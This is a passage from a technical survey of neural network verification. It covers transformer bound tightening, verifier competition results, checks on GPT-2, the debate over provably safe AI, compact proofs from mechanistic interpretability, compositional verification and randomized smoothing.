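Swapping q and k gives q·k ≤ q + 3k − 3. Lower bounds, such as q·k ≥ q + k − 1, follow in the same way. All these bounds are affine, so a verifier can use them in the backward calculation described for image classifiers.

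Which of the two upper bounds is tighter depends on q and k. At q = 3 and k = 1, the product is 3. The bound q + 3k − 3 gives exactly 3, while 3q + k − 3 gives 7. At q = 1 and k = 3, the two bounds swap values.

Splitting the range of q at 2 also helps. For q between 2 and 3, the same argument gives q·k ≤ 3q + 2k − 6, which lowers the bound at q = 3 and k = 1 from 7 to 5. α,β-CROWN has a component for this kind of search, called GenBaB. Fixing a ReLU as on or off makes its bound exact, but a curved function is still curved on each part after a split, so each split reduces the error without removing it. A property that holds with no margin may therefore never be proved, however long the search runs.

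Verifiers can also use the fact that softmax weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens, whose weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal at 0.5. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token must have the largest.

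Verifiers can sometimes handle networks that contain curved functions. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks that predict settings for a power grid. They have up to 680,000 parameters and include sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids (S-shaped curves). Ladner and colleagues report that, with an average time limit of ten minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances and PyRAT solved 40.

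### The vision-transformer benchmark

The competition's transformer benchmark has two networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. They have two or three layers, three attention heads and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, kept them this small because transformers are hard to verify. The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses fixed constants after training and is therefore affine. The networks classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly.

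Each of the 200 specifications lets every pixel value change by up to 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. α,β-CROWN did about as well on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose ReLU networks have at least 30 times as many parameters.

ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, but this benchmark can hardly expose a false proof. None of the tools found a counterexample, and if all 200 properties hold, a program that always printed "proved" would have received the same score.

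ACT's results on other benchmarks do not suggest such a large lead. It proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties. On a benchmark with sigmoids, where eight properties are false, it found one counterexample and received penalties for the other seven. Those penalties could be for false proofs or invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's 123 is therefore the safer figure for what tools can currently prove, although none of this shows that ACT's transformer proofs are wrong.

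### Tighter bounds and more memory

Liu, Zhang and Zhao tried to improve the bounds on products. An earlier method by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues always uses the same one of the two upper bounds. Taking whichever is lower at each point would be better, but the result has a bend in it. They noticed that a ReLU can express this bend. In the example above, the lower of the two bounds is

3q + k − 3 − ReLU(2q − 2k)

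A verifier can then replace the ReLU with a line of adjustable slope α, as α-CROWN does. With α at ½, the bound becomes 2q + 2k − 3, which gives 5 at both awkward corners instead of 7 at one and 3 at the other. The BuFFeT tool either sets each α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule or adjusts all the α's together to prove the property. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, also makes the bounds on these products adjustable.

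BuFFeT was tested on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had between one and six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with about 14.5 million parameters. The specifications let the embedding of one word change by up to epsilon, and BuFFeT searched for the largest epsilon it could prove safe. With one layer, it did about as well as Shi's method. With six, the version that adjusts the α's proved an epsilon at best 3.6 times as large as Shi's method did, and on TinyBERT at best about 2.7 times as large. The models use a simplified normalisation that does not divide by the standard deviation.

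Memory is another limit, because a verifier normally keeps the network's weights and its own tables of coefficients on a single graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread them across two processors, using techniques from the training of large models.

One technique, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the coefficients across processors. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and more than a billion weights, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks it must use the looser interval bounds for some inner neurons. In a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds were off by more than 700, which made them useless for most purposes.

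The other technique stores the weights in pieces and assembles each layer only when the calculation reaches it. The bounds are identical to those computed on one processor, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. A proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network was completed with this method. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable α's took up most of the memory, and this technique does not divide them.

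### Checks on GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues apply verification to GPT-2. They enclose sets of values in polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides and represent a product of two uncertain values exactly. They ask, among other things, whether an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when every number in every embedding may change by up to epsilon.

For the first layer, their method can be used to answer this without sampling. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in that layer as detectors of repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, and with epsilon at 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could prove that one head's top choice was stable in all 60, but could prove this for the other head in only one. These proofs cover only a small part of the model and don't guarantee anything about its output.

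Zhang and colleagues' results for the whole GPT-2 model are weaker than proofs. Their method replaces a stack of layers with a linear approximation plus an allowance for error. For GPT-2, it estimates this allowance from sampled inputs and doubles it, but an input outside the sample could have an error larger than the allowance. They call the results sound, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. They also give a formula for an allowance that is certain to be large enough. On a small test network, that allowance was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one, which would make many proofs fail.

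On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) with eight-token inputs, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked GPT-2 one layer at a time. They studied simpler networks that researchers train to imitate parts of a language model in order to see what those parts respond to. Their verifier bounds how far the imitation can differ from the original on a given set of values. Current verifiers cannot carry a set of prompts through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's set from the values that altered versions of a sentence produce there. The imitations were least accurate in the later layers. Retraining one with the verifier's bounds reduced the largest possible difference by about 90%.

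*ZonoGPT* (September 2026) proposes a similar way of enclosing values in large GPT models. It is by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, whose group develops NeuralSAT.

### The gap to deployed models

Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which is about 13 million times as many as the larger network in the competition's transformer benchmark and 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. At four bytes each, its weights would fill the memory of 84 graphics processors of the kind that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used, and a verifier would need more memory to store bounds.

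The number of parameters is only part of the problem, as the VGG16 results showed. Prompt length matters too, because attention compares tokens in pairs. Eight tokens form 64 query-key pairs per head, while a prompt of 100,000 tokens forms up to ten billion. A chatbot also runs its network once for every token of its answer and feeds each token back in, so a small uncertainty about one token can lead to entirely different text later.

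A faster verifier with unlimited memory would reduce these difficulties, but it would still need a set of prompts to check and a condition for the answers to meet.

### Prompts are discrete

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, prompts of 20 tokens, more than the 2^300 conceivable activation patterns of an ACAS Xu network. A small colour image has far more barely altered versions, but a verifier can enclose all of them in one small box. These images look the same, so the network should treat them the same way. Prompts are difficult because they have no such neighbourhoods, not because there are so many of them. Changing a single token can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

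Many verifiers use boxes around the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an epsilon of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A box of that size contains only one real prompt, which anyone could check by running the model once. The other points in the box are lists of numbers that no text produces. A proof about such a box may still show something about how stable the model's internal calculations are, but it does not protect against a user who rewords a request.

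Ladner and Althoff describe a set that does contain other prompts, built by forming the smallest convex set around the embeddings of all of each token's synonyms. If each of 20 words has five synonyms, the sentence has 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, versions, and 20 convex sets cover them all. These sets also contain points that correspond to no word, so a proof can fail even when the property holds for every real sentence. They are also much larger than the usual boxes, which makes the bounds looser.

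Verification can also be limited to a short list of prompts. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), researchers verified a small mechanism for closing quotation marks in a model of GPT-2's size, on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. They first removed the model's normalisation and replaced some of its attention heads with short programs. They present the method as a way to check claims about particular mechanisms, not as end-to-end verification.

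Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier that can only run the model has to try every string of tokens in the worst case. They propose translating the model into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one token at a time and has a weight for each move between states. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives a number for the whole text, such as its probability. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing automata and checking their properties.

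The translation covers a transformer with one layer and has two steps. The first step, which is exact, rewrites attention as a network that reads the tokens in order and keeps running totals for the softmax. The second step approximates that network with an automaton. This approximation requires a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would have 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or about 6 × 10^18 entries. A practical version would have to use a small part of the table. Any proof about the automaton would apply to the transformer only as far as the approximation is accurate.

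### Nobody has defined "harmless"

For an image classifier, local robustness is a reasonable substitute for correctness, because tiny changes to an image should never change its label. It is less suitable for language models. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be faults, but others may be reasonable, since synonyms often differ in meaning or tone. A verifier can distinguish the two only if someone specifies which changes are acceptable.

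The competition's sentence classifiers show how a precise rule for text is currently written. One is trained to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs uses 30 of them to classify the sentence. Each specification is made by generating variants of a sentence, with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases, and drawing the smallest box around their numerical versions. The network must put every point in the box in the right class.

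α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of these instances. The property held for 418 and failed for 662. Even where it holds, the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box.

Researchers could define a harmful answer in the same way, by training a classifier to recognise harm, and then try to prove that a language model never produces an answer the classifier rejects. The guarantee would be only as good as the classifier, which is itself a network that makes mistakes. The same text can also be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Some narrower rules are easy to state, for example that a reply must never contain a certain password. A simple filter can enforce that rule without any proof about the network, although it would miss a password spelled backwards.

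### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless think that advanced AI will need mathematical proofs of safety. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only reliable way to control systems more intelligent than people, because no amount of intelligence can make a proved theorem false. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may be extremely hard, so a small trusted checker could accept proofs from an untrusted AI. They suggest using AI to extract what a huge network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, then verifying the code, which is easier than verifying the network directly.

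David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

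The competition's drone-control benchmark is a small example. A small network models the drone's motion, and the Lyapunov condition is the specification.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) challenges the assumption that proofs about such models apply to the real world. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to a physical system only if the model describes that system accurately. Dickson argues that the most serious threats, such as engineered diseases, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail, and whose starting conditions nobody could measure precisely enough. A buyer also cannot check a claim about a physical machine just by reading a proof, because someone has to inspect the machine. Dickson did not expect AI to solve these problems before it became dangerous.

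Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be exact. Engineers build safe bridges without predicting the path of every lorry, by assuming loads heavier than any they expect. A world model can similarly allow for everything that might happen and more, as a relaxation does for a network. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler system when they differ. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the world model.

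This reply is convincing for drones and power grids, where engineers know the physics and can state what must not happen. It is much weaker for a chatbot that advises millions of people. A model of the world that allowed for everything people might do with that advice would probably rule out almost any useful answer. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which dangers people can model, so better verifiers would not settle it.

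### Verifying what surrounds the network

Both sides can accept proofs about simpler parts of a system. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a program that blocks spending above 100 dollars a day. A proof that the program enforces this limit is valid whatever the network does, so the network's size doesn't matter. The proof does not show that the agent spends the money sensibly, or that it cannot persuade someone to pay by another route.

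Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, verified language models together with a small simulated world. In one task, the model must cross a frozen lake of 16 squares, four of them holes. It moves in the direction it chooses only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Their program prompts the model for a move on each square it can reach, using at most 11 prompts, and a standard tool then calculates the exact probability of falling in.

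The method uses only the model's answers, so it works for a model of any size. The model must always give the same answer to the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues ensure by fixing the random seed. The world must also have few enough situations to list. The language models they tested generally did worse than networks trained specifically for the tasks.

AI can now write some proofs about ordinary software. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) had language models write GPU kernels, the short programs that carry out steps such as softmax on a graphics processor. The models also had to prove that each kernel matched its specification, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proofs cover floating-point numbers, under stated assumptions. They help close the gap between a network as a mathematical function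 and the program that runs, but they do not show that the network's answers are good.

*LARK* (2026) reports language models' success rates on similar work. GLM 5.3 proved the correctness of 10 of 12 kernels written in a low-level language for Nvidia processors, including those for softmax, GELU and layer normalisation. It ran out of budget on the other two. For each successful proof, it read an average of 315 million tokens and wrote eight million. GPT-6 Luna completed only three of the 12.

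These kernel proofs do not have to split softmax and GELU into ranges, even though both functions are curved. A kernel is a short program with a known purpose, so one argument that follows the code can cover all inputs. Nobody has a comparable explanation for most of what a trained network does, so a verifier has to work through cases instead.

Proofs about ordinary software have been rare mainly because they take experts so much time, which AI can reduce. Verifiers already produce proofs about networks automatically, so the main problem there is the length of the proofs. As explained earlier, some true properties of networks probably have no short proof for an AI to find. AI can still write better verifiers, as Vibecheck shows, and it may find short proofs where they exist by working out how a network computes its answers.

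## A small transformer whose algorithm is known: shorter proofs from structure

Mechanistic interpretability aims to work out how a trained network computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge makes proofs shorter. They trained transformers on a task simple enough to understand almost completely, then wrote proofs of the transformers' accuracy that used different amounts of that understanding.

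### Finding the largest of four numbers

Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. It has one layer with a single attention head, no ReLUs and about 8,300 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting weights, and on average they answer 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

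The models all solve the task in much the same way. A number's attention score depends almost entirely on the number itself and rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1. After softmax, each number therefore gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. For the input 12, 50, 47, 3, the number 50 receives almost 98% of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to into the output scores, and 50 gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

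The theorems have the form "this model answers at least 95% of all inputs correctly". Unlike a local robustness result, such a theorem covers the whole input space, but it guarantees nothing about the remaining 5%.

The first part of each proof is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation gives a valid lower bound on accuracy for any model of this design. The second part is a record of running that calculation on one model's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. If the calculation is based on a wrong explanation of how the model works, the bound is still valid but will probably be low.

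### Fewer cases, looser bounds

The simplest proof runs the model on every input. It needs no understanding and gives the exact accuracy.

A much shorter proof uses the way attention averages. Take an input whose largest number is m and whose last number is q, with a and b as the other two. The model computes its answer at the last position, so q plays a special role. A wrong answer's lead over the right one is a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers, plus a term that depends only on q. Multiplying by the sum of the softmax exponentials, which is always positive, does not change the sign and leaves one term for each number:

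f(m) + f(q) + f(a) + f(b)

The wrong answer scores lower than the right one if this total is negative. Suppose the model is right on the input with two a's and on the input with two b's. Then f(m) + f(q) + 2f(a) and f(m) + f(q) + 2f(b) are both negative. Their average is the total above, so that total is also negative and the model is right on the mixed input too. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Word order has small effects, which the proof covers by assuming the worst order each time.

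There are about 87,000 ways to choose the largest number, the last number and a third one. Gross and colleagues call the proof cubic because this count grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The proof loses some accuracy because it counts a mixed input as proved only if the model is right on all the simpler inputs that cover it.

The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention falls steeply as numbers get smaller. They group all numbers far enough below the largest one and assume the worst case for the group. They save more work by bounding different parts of the calculation separately, which can make the bound much looser. Suppose one part equals −y and another equals y plus a small term, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is never far below zero, but minimising them separately gives about −10, because it sets y to 10 in the first part and to 0 in the second. Averaging the second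 part over the small term and moving that average into the first part before minimising removes most of the error.

The table gives average results over 151 models for four numbers and another 151 for twenty:

| Proof | Operations, 4 numbers | Accuracy proved, 4 numbers | Operations, 20 numbers | Accuracy proved, 20 numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^148 | not feasible |
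| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^29 | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^24 | 56.1% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^24 | 48.6% |

With four numbers, the cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Going from cubic to sub-cubic reduces the operations by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. With twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes under two minutes. Knowing the mechanism therefore matters much more as the inputs get longer.

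Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. They also tested the strategies on 604 models that read 5, 10 or 20 numbers. To measure how much understanding of the model a strategy uses, they counted the numbers needed to describe the model's behaviour once the strategy's assumptions are granted. Brute force needs 2^30 numbers, since it treats the model as a list of 64 scores for each of 2^24 inputs. The cubic proof needs about 2^14 and the sub-cubic ones about 2^13 or 2^12. Shorter proofs tended to need fewer numbers.

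The accuracy of an explanation, as well as its detail, affects how tight the bound is. Some sub-cubic proofs treat a number's attention score as depending only on the number's size. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models that came closer to behaving this way.

### Small errors that add up

No real model matches its explanation exactly, so a proof has to bound the difference. The attention scores in these models come from multiplying four tables of weights. The product is very close to a simple pattern in which only the size of the attended number matters, and its strongest component is about 620 times as large as the next.

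To shorten the proof by avoiding the work of multiplying out the tables, Gross and colleagues tried to approximate each of the four tables by a simple pattern and to bound what was left over. Each leftover was small, but the researchers knew nothing about how the leftovers fit together, so they had to assume the worst possible combination. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

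A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose all entries in the four leftover tables have the same size but random signs. In these models, each entry of the product is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. The signs mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about 181 times the size of one term (181 is the square root of 32,768). A proof that cannot use the cancellation must allow for all 32,768 terms having the same sign, which makes its bound about 181 times larger than the typical sum. More layers would widen the gap.

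Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless and consider them a key obstacle. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors in a network cancel. One alternative they suggest is to estimate what typically happens instead of bounding the worst case, but such estimates are not proofs.

### From hand-written explanations to larger models

The models above have no ReLUs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a layer of 512 ReLUs in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that the neurons perform numerical integration. Each neuron contributes roughly the area of a thin rectangle under a known curve, and the exact area under that curve has a simple formula. The widths of the rectangles and the maximum steepness of the curve are enough to bound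 the layer's error.

This takes time proportional to the number of parameters, without listing activation patterns or running the layer on all 59² inputs. However, Yip and colleagues aimed for a modest bound, an error smaller than the signal itself. The bound applies to one layer and doesn't guarantee the whole model's accuracy.

A failed proof can also expose a poor explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that receive two reorderings of five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier papers gave different explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either. Their own explanation relies on a symmetry that lets them check an idealised version of the network on all 14,400 inputs with one run. They then bound how far the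 real network departs from the idealised one.

On 100 trained networks, this took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but for about half it proved nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. They warn that a poor bound is weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof itself may be what makes the bound loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simple ones give shorter proofs.

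In all these cases, people had to work out the mechanism and write the proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe instead. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe a model's internal values at many layers as combinations of a few active "features". The recipe bounds the error of this description layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error in that layer)

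where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 in every layer, ten layers would multiply the first error by 1,024. Much of the new error arises when several features feed the same neuron, because the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. Penalising such overlaps while training the crosscoder raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in the quality of the description.

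The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative for single layers but uninformative for the whole model, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* concludes that the procedure is not yet practical for large models. The procedure removes the need for hand-written proofs, but errors still accumulate.

Verification can support interpretability in return. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), by Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan, uses existing verifiers to search a vision model for a circuit, a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. The verifier proves that the circuit matches the full model on a continuous set of inputs, whereas earlier methods relied on tests.

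### Networks with the structure built in

Instead of looking for structure after training, a designer can choose an architecture that has it from the start. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* analyses two-level lattice networks, which people also call TLL networks. These are ReLU networks that compute the largest of several values, each of which is the smallest of several affine functions. The toy network's function can take this form:

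y = the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1

Here each group contains a single function, so there is no smallest value to take. The four functions are the ones in the table of activation patterns.

To verify a TLL network, the algorithm finds the hyperplane on which each pair of the network's affine functions is equal. These hyperplanes cut the input space into pieces. Within each piece, the functions rank in the same order, so the network's output equals the same function throughout, and linear programs can check it. Ten affine functions form 45 pairs, and 45 hyperplanes make at most 1,036 pieces with two inputs and about 1.4 million with five.

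For a fixed number of inputs, the running time is polynomial in the number of neurons. It is exponential in the number of inputs, so the result does not conflict with the NP-completeness proof. Even with few inputs, the polynomial can grow quickly. Doubling the number of affine functions multiplies the maximum number of pieces by about 16 with two inputs and by about 1,000 with five.

The other catch is that, although any function an ordinary ReLU network computes has a TLL version, that version may be enormous. A TLL version of the small tent network would have to store more than a million affine functions, one for each linear piece. This moves the difficulty from the verifier's search to the size of the network. The format is not always wasteful, though, because a TLL network needs to store an affine function only once, even if it applies in many separate places.

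The competition's TLL benchmark, which the best tools solved completely, does not test this special algorithm, because those tools are general-purpose verifiers.

### Proving the parts separately

Compositional verification splits a network into consecutive parts and proves a property of each. For example, if one proof shows that the first half maps every allowed input into some set, and another shows that the second half maps everything in that set to an acceptable output, then the whole network meets its specification. The method does not require understanding the network or choosing a special architecture.

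This can greatly reduce the number of patterns to check in the worst case. A network with 100 undecided neurons has up to 2^100 patterns, while two halves with 50 undecided neurons each have up to 2^50 per half. But finding a good intermediate set usually takes several proofs about the first half, and a loose set can leave more neurons undecided in the second half.

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automate the search for intermediate sets. Their tool, CoVeNN, uses boxes, which give each value passed between the parts a lower and an upper limit. One of their examples has two such values:

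| How the tool gets the box | First value | Second value | First part proved? | Second part proved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick bounds on the first part | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | yes | no |
| Sampled outputs of the first part | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | no | – |
| A guess between the two | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | no | – |
| The guess, widened to what the verifier could prove | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | yes | yes |

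The failed attempt in the third row is useful because the verifier reports how much the attempt missed by. Widening the box by that amount gives a box that is guaranteed to hold, and here the wider box is still tight enough to finish the proof.

Duong and colleagues built CoVeNN mainly to save memory. They tested it on seven networks with 20 properties each, using a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. On their own, NeuralSAT proved 14 of the 140 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 11, and both often ran out of memory. CoVeNN proved 95 with NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier and 59 with α,β-CROWN. Without the step that refines the boxes, it proved 45. CoVeNN cut the largest network, which had 110 layers and about a million neurons, into three parts and proved 13 of its 20 properties.

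The networks were chosen to strain memory, so these gains do not mean CoVeNN would do seven times better on the competition's benchmarks. The largest had only 706,000 parameters, far fewer than VGG16, which α,β-CROWN could handle whole.

CoVeNN uses a box to summarize the values that pass between the parts, but a box ignores any connection between those values. Cutting the toy network just after its ReLUs gives only the interval bound of 4, even with the tightest valid box, so refining the box cannot help. Duong and colleagues reduce this loss of precision by preferring to cut where few values pass through. When CoVeNN cannot prove a property, it returns "unknown" instead of a counterexample, because a value in the box that leads to a violation may be one that the first part never produces.

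The same idea can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the system around it. The ACAS Xu proofs don't establish whether the aircraft collide. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to split such a problem into two proofs. A verifier proves that the network meets a specification, and a person uses that specification in a computer-checked proof about the physical system. This assumes that someone can find a specification strong enough for the second proof and weak enough for the network to meet.

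Ladner and Althoff propose verifying language models one layer at a time. Each layer of GPT-2 would get a box of allowed input values, and the verifier would have to show that every output of one layer falls inside the next layer's box. The boxes they can currently handle are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6. Enlarging one box produces a larger set of outputs, so later boxes may also have to grow. Ladner and Althoff suggest spending more time on tighter bounds or retraining some layers to be more robust, but leave both to future work.

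## Guarantees from random sampling

Random sampling treats the network as a black box, whereas nearly all the methods so far analyse its weights. A tester runs the network on many random inputs, counts the failures and draws a statistical conclusion about the remaining inputs. This doesn't involve activation patterns, and the total computing time is the number of runs times the time per run, so the method works for a network with a trillion parameters as well as for one with nine. But the guarantee is weaker, because it holds only with a stated confidence, and often only for inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution.

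### Three divided by n

Suppose a network fails on a share q of inputs. The chance that n independent random inputs all pass is (1 − q)^n. If q is larger than about 3/n, this chance is below 5%, because e^−3 is about 0.05. So n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This bound is 0.3% for a thousand trials and 0.0003% for a million.

This failure rate applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from, so it can mean little when an adversary chooses the input. In the networks built from 3-SAT puzzles, for example, counterexamples consist only of exact 0s and 1s. A real number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being either, so the failure rate is zero whether or not the puzzle has a solution. A billion trials without a failure would correctly bound the rate at three in a billion, but they wouldn't show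 whether a counterexample exists.

More realistic failures can be almost as hard to find by random sampling. If a classifier fails only when 100 particular pixels are all in the upper half of their allowed ranges, a random image triggers the failure with probability 2^−100, or about 10^−30. An attacker who follows the network's gradients may find such an image in a few steps.

### Voting under noise

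Randomized smoothing uses random samples to get a guarantee against attackers, but it has to replace the original classifier with a smoothed one. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, drawing a separate random number for each pixel value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and records which class the original classifier chooses. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the original is most likely to choose over all possible noise.

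Two earlier groups had proved that such a vote resists small changes to the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that one can guarantee from the vote alone:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the winning class's share of the vote, which must be above ½, and Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of the bell curve to lie below it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The radius limits the straight-line distance between the two images (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 allows one value to change over its full range, 100 values to change by 25/255 each, or 1,000 values to change by 8/255 each.

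The proof calculates the most votes that the winning class, A, can lose when an attacker moves the image by a distance r. It assumes only that the original classifier chooses A with probability p under noise around the unaltered image. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, A loses the most votes if a flat boundary perpendicular to the move separates A from everything else, with A on the side the attacker is leaving. For A to have probability p, this boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the unaltered image. The move brings the image closer to the boundary by r. If r is smaller than the radius, the altered image is still on A's side, so more than half of the noise falls there and A wins. In the example, a move of 1 leaves the boundary 0.16 away, and A still gets at least 63% of the vote.

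The argument uses nothing about the classifier except p, so the network can have any size and any activation functions. The radius cannot be increased without more information about the classifier, because for any longer move there is a classifier with the same p whose vote changes.

The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the original network may still change its answer after a much smaller change to the input. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote, which means running the network many times for each answer.

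### What the vote costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is ½ or less, they issue no certificate. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 of them could include about ten false ones.

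For ImageNet photographs and a 50-layer network, this took 110 seconds per image. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would need about 24 million copies. Answering without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to give an answer for 12% of images.

On 500 ImageNet test images, with the best σ for each radius, the results in 2019 were:

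| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

At the time, no other certified method had worked on full-size ImageNet. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71%. They used a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images, to remove most of the noise before an ordinary classifier labeled the images.

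### Small changes to every pixel

Most of the image specifications in earlier sections let every value change by up to epsilon. If all d values change by epsilon, the image moves a distance of epsilon × √d. A full-size ImageNet image has 150,528 values, whose square root is 388. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers an epsilon of 0.003, which is less than one step on a 255-step scale.

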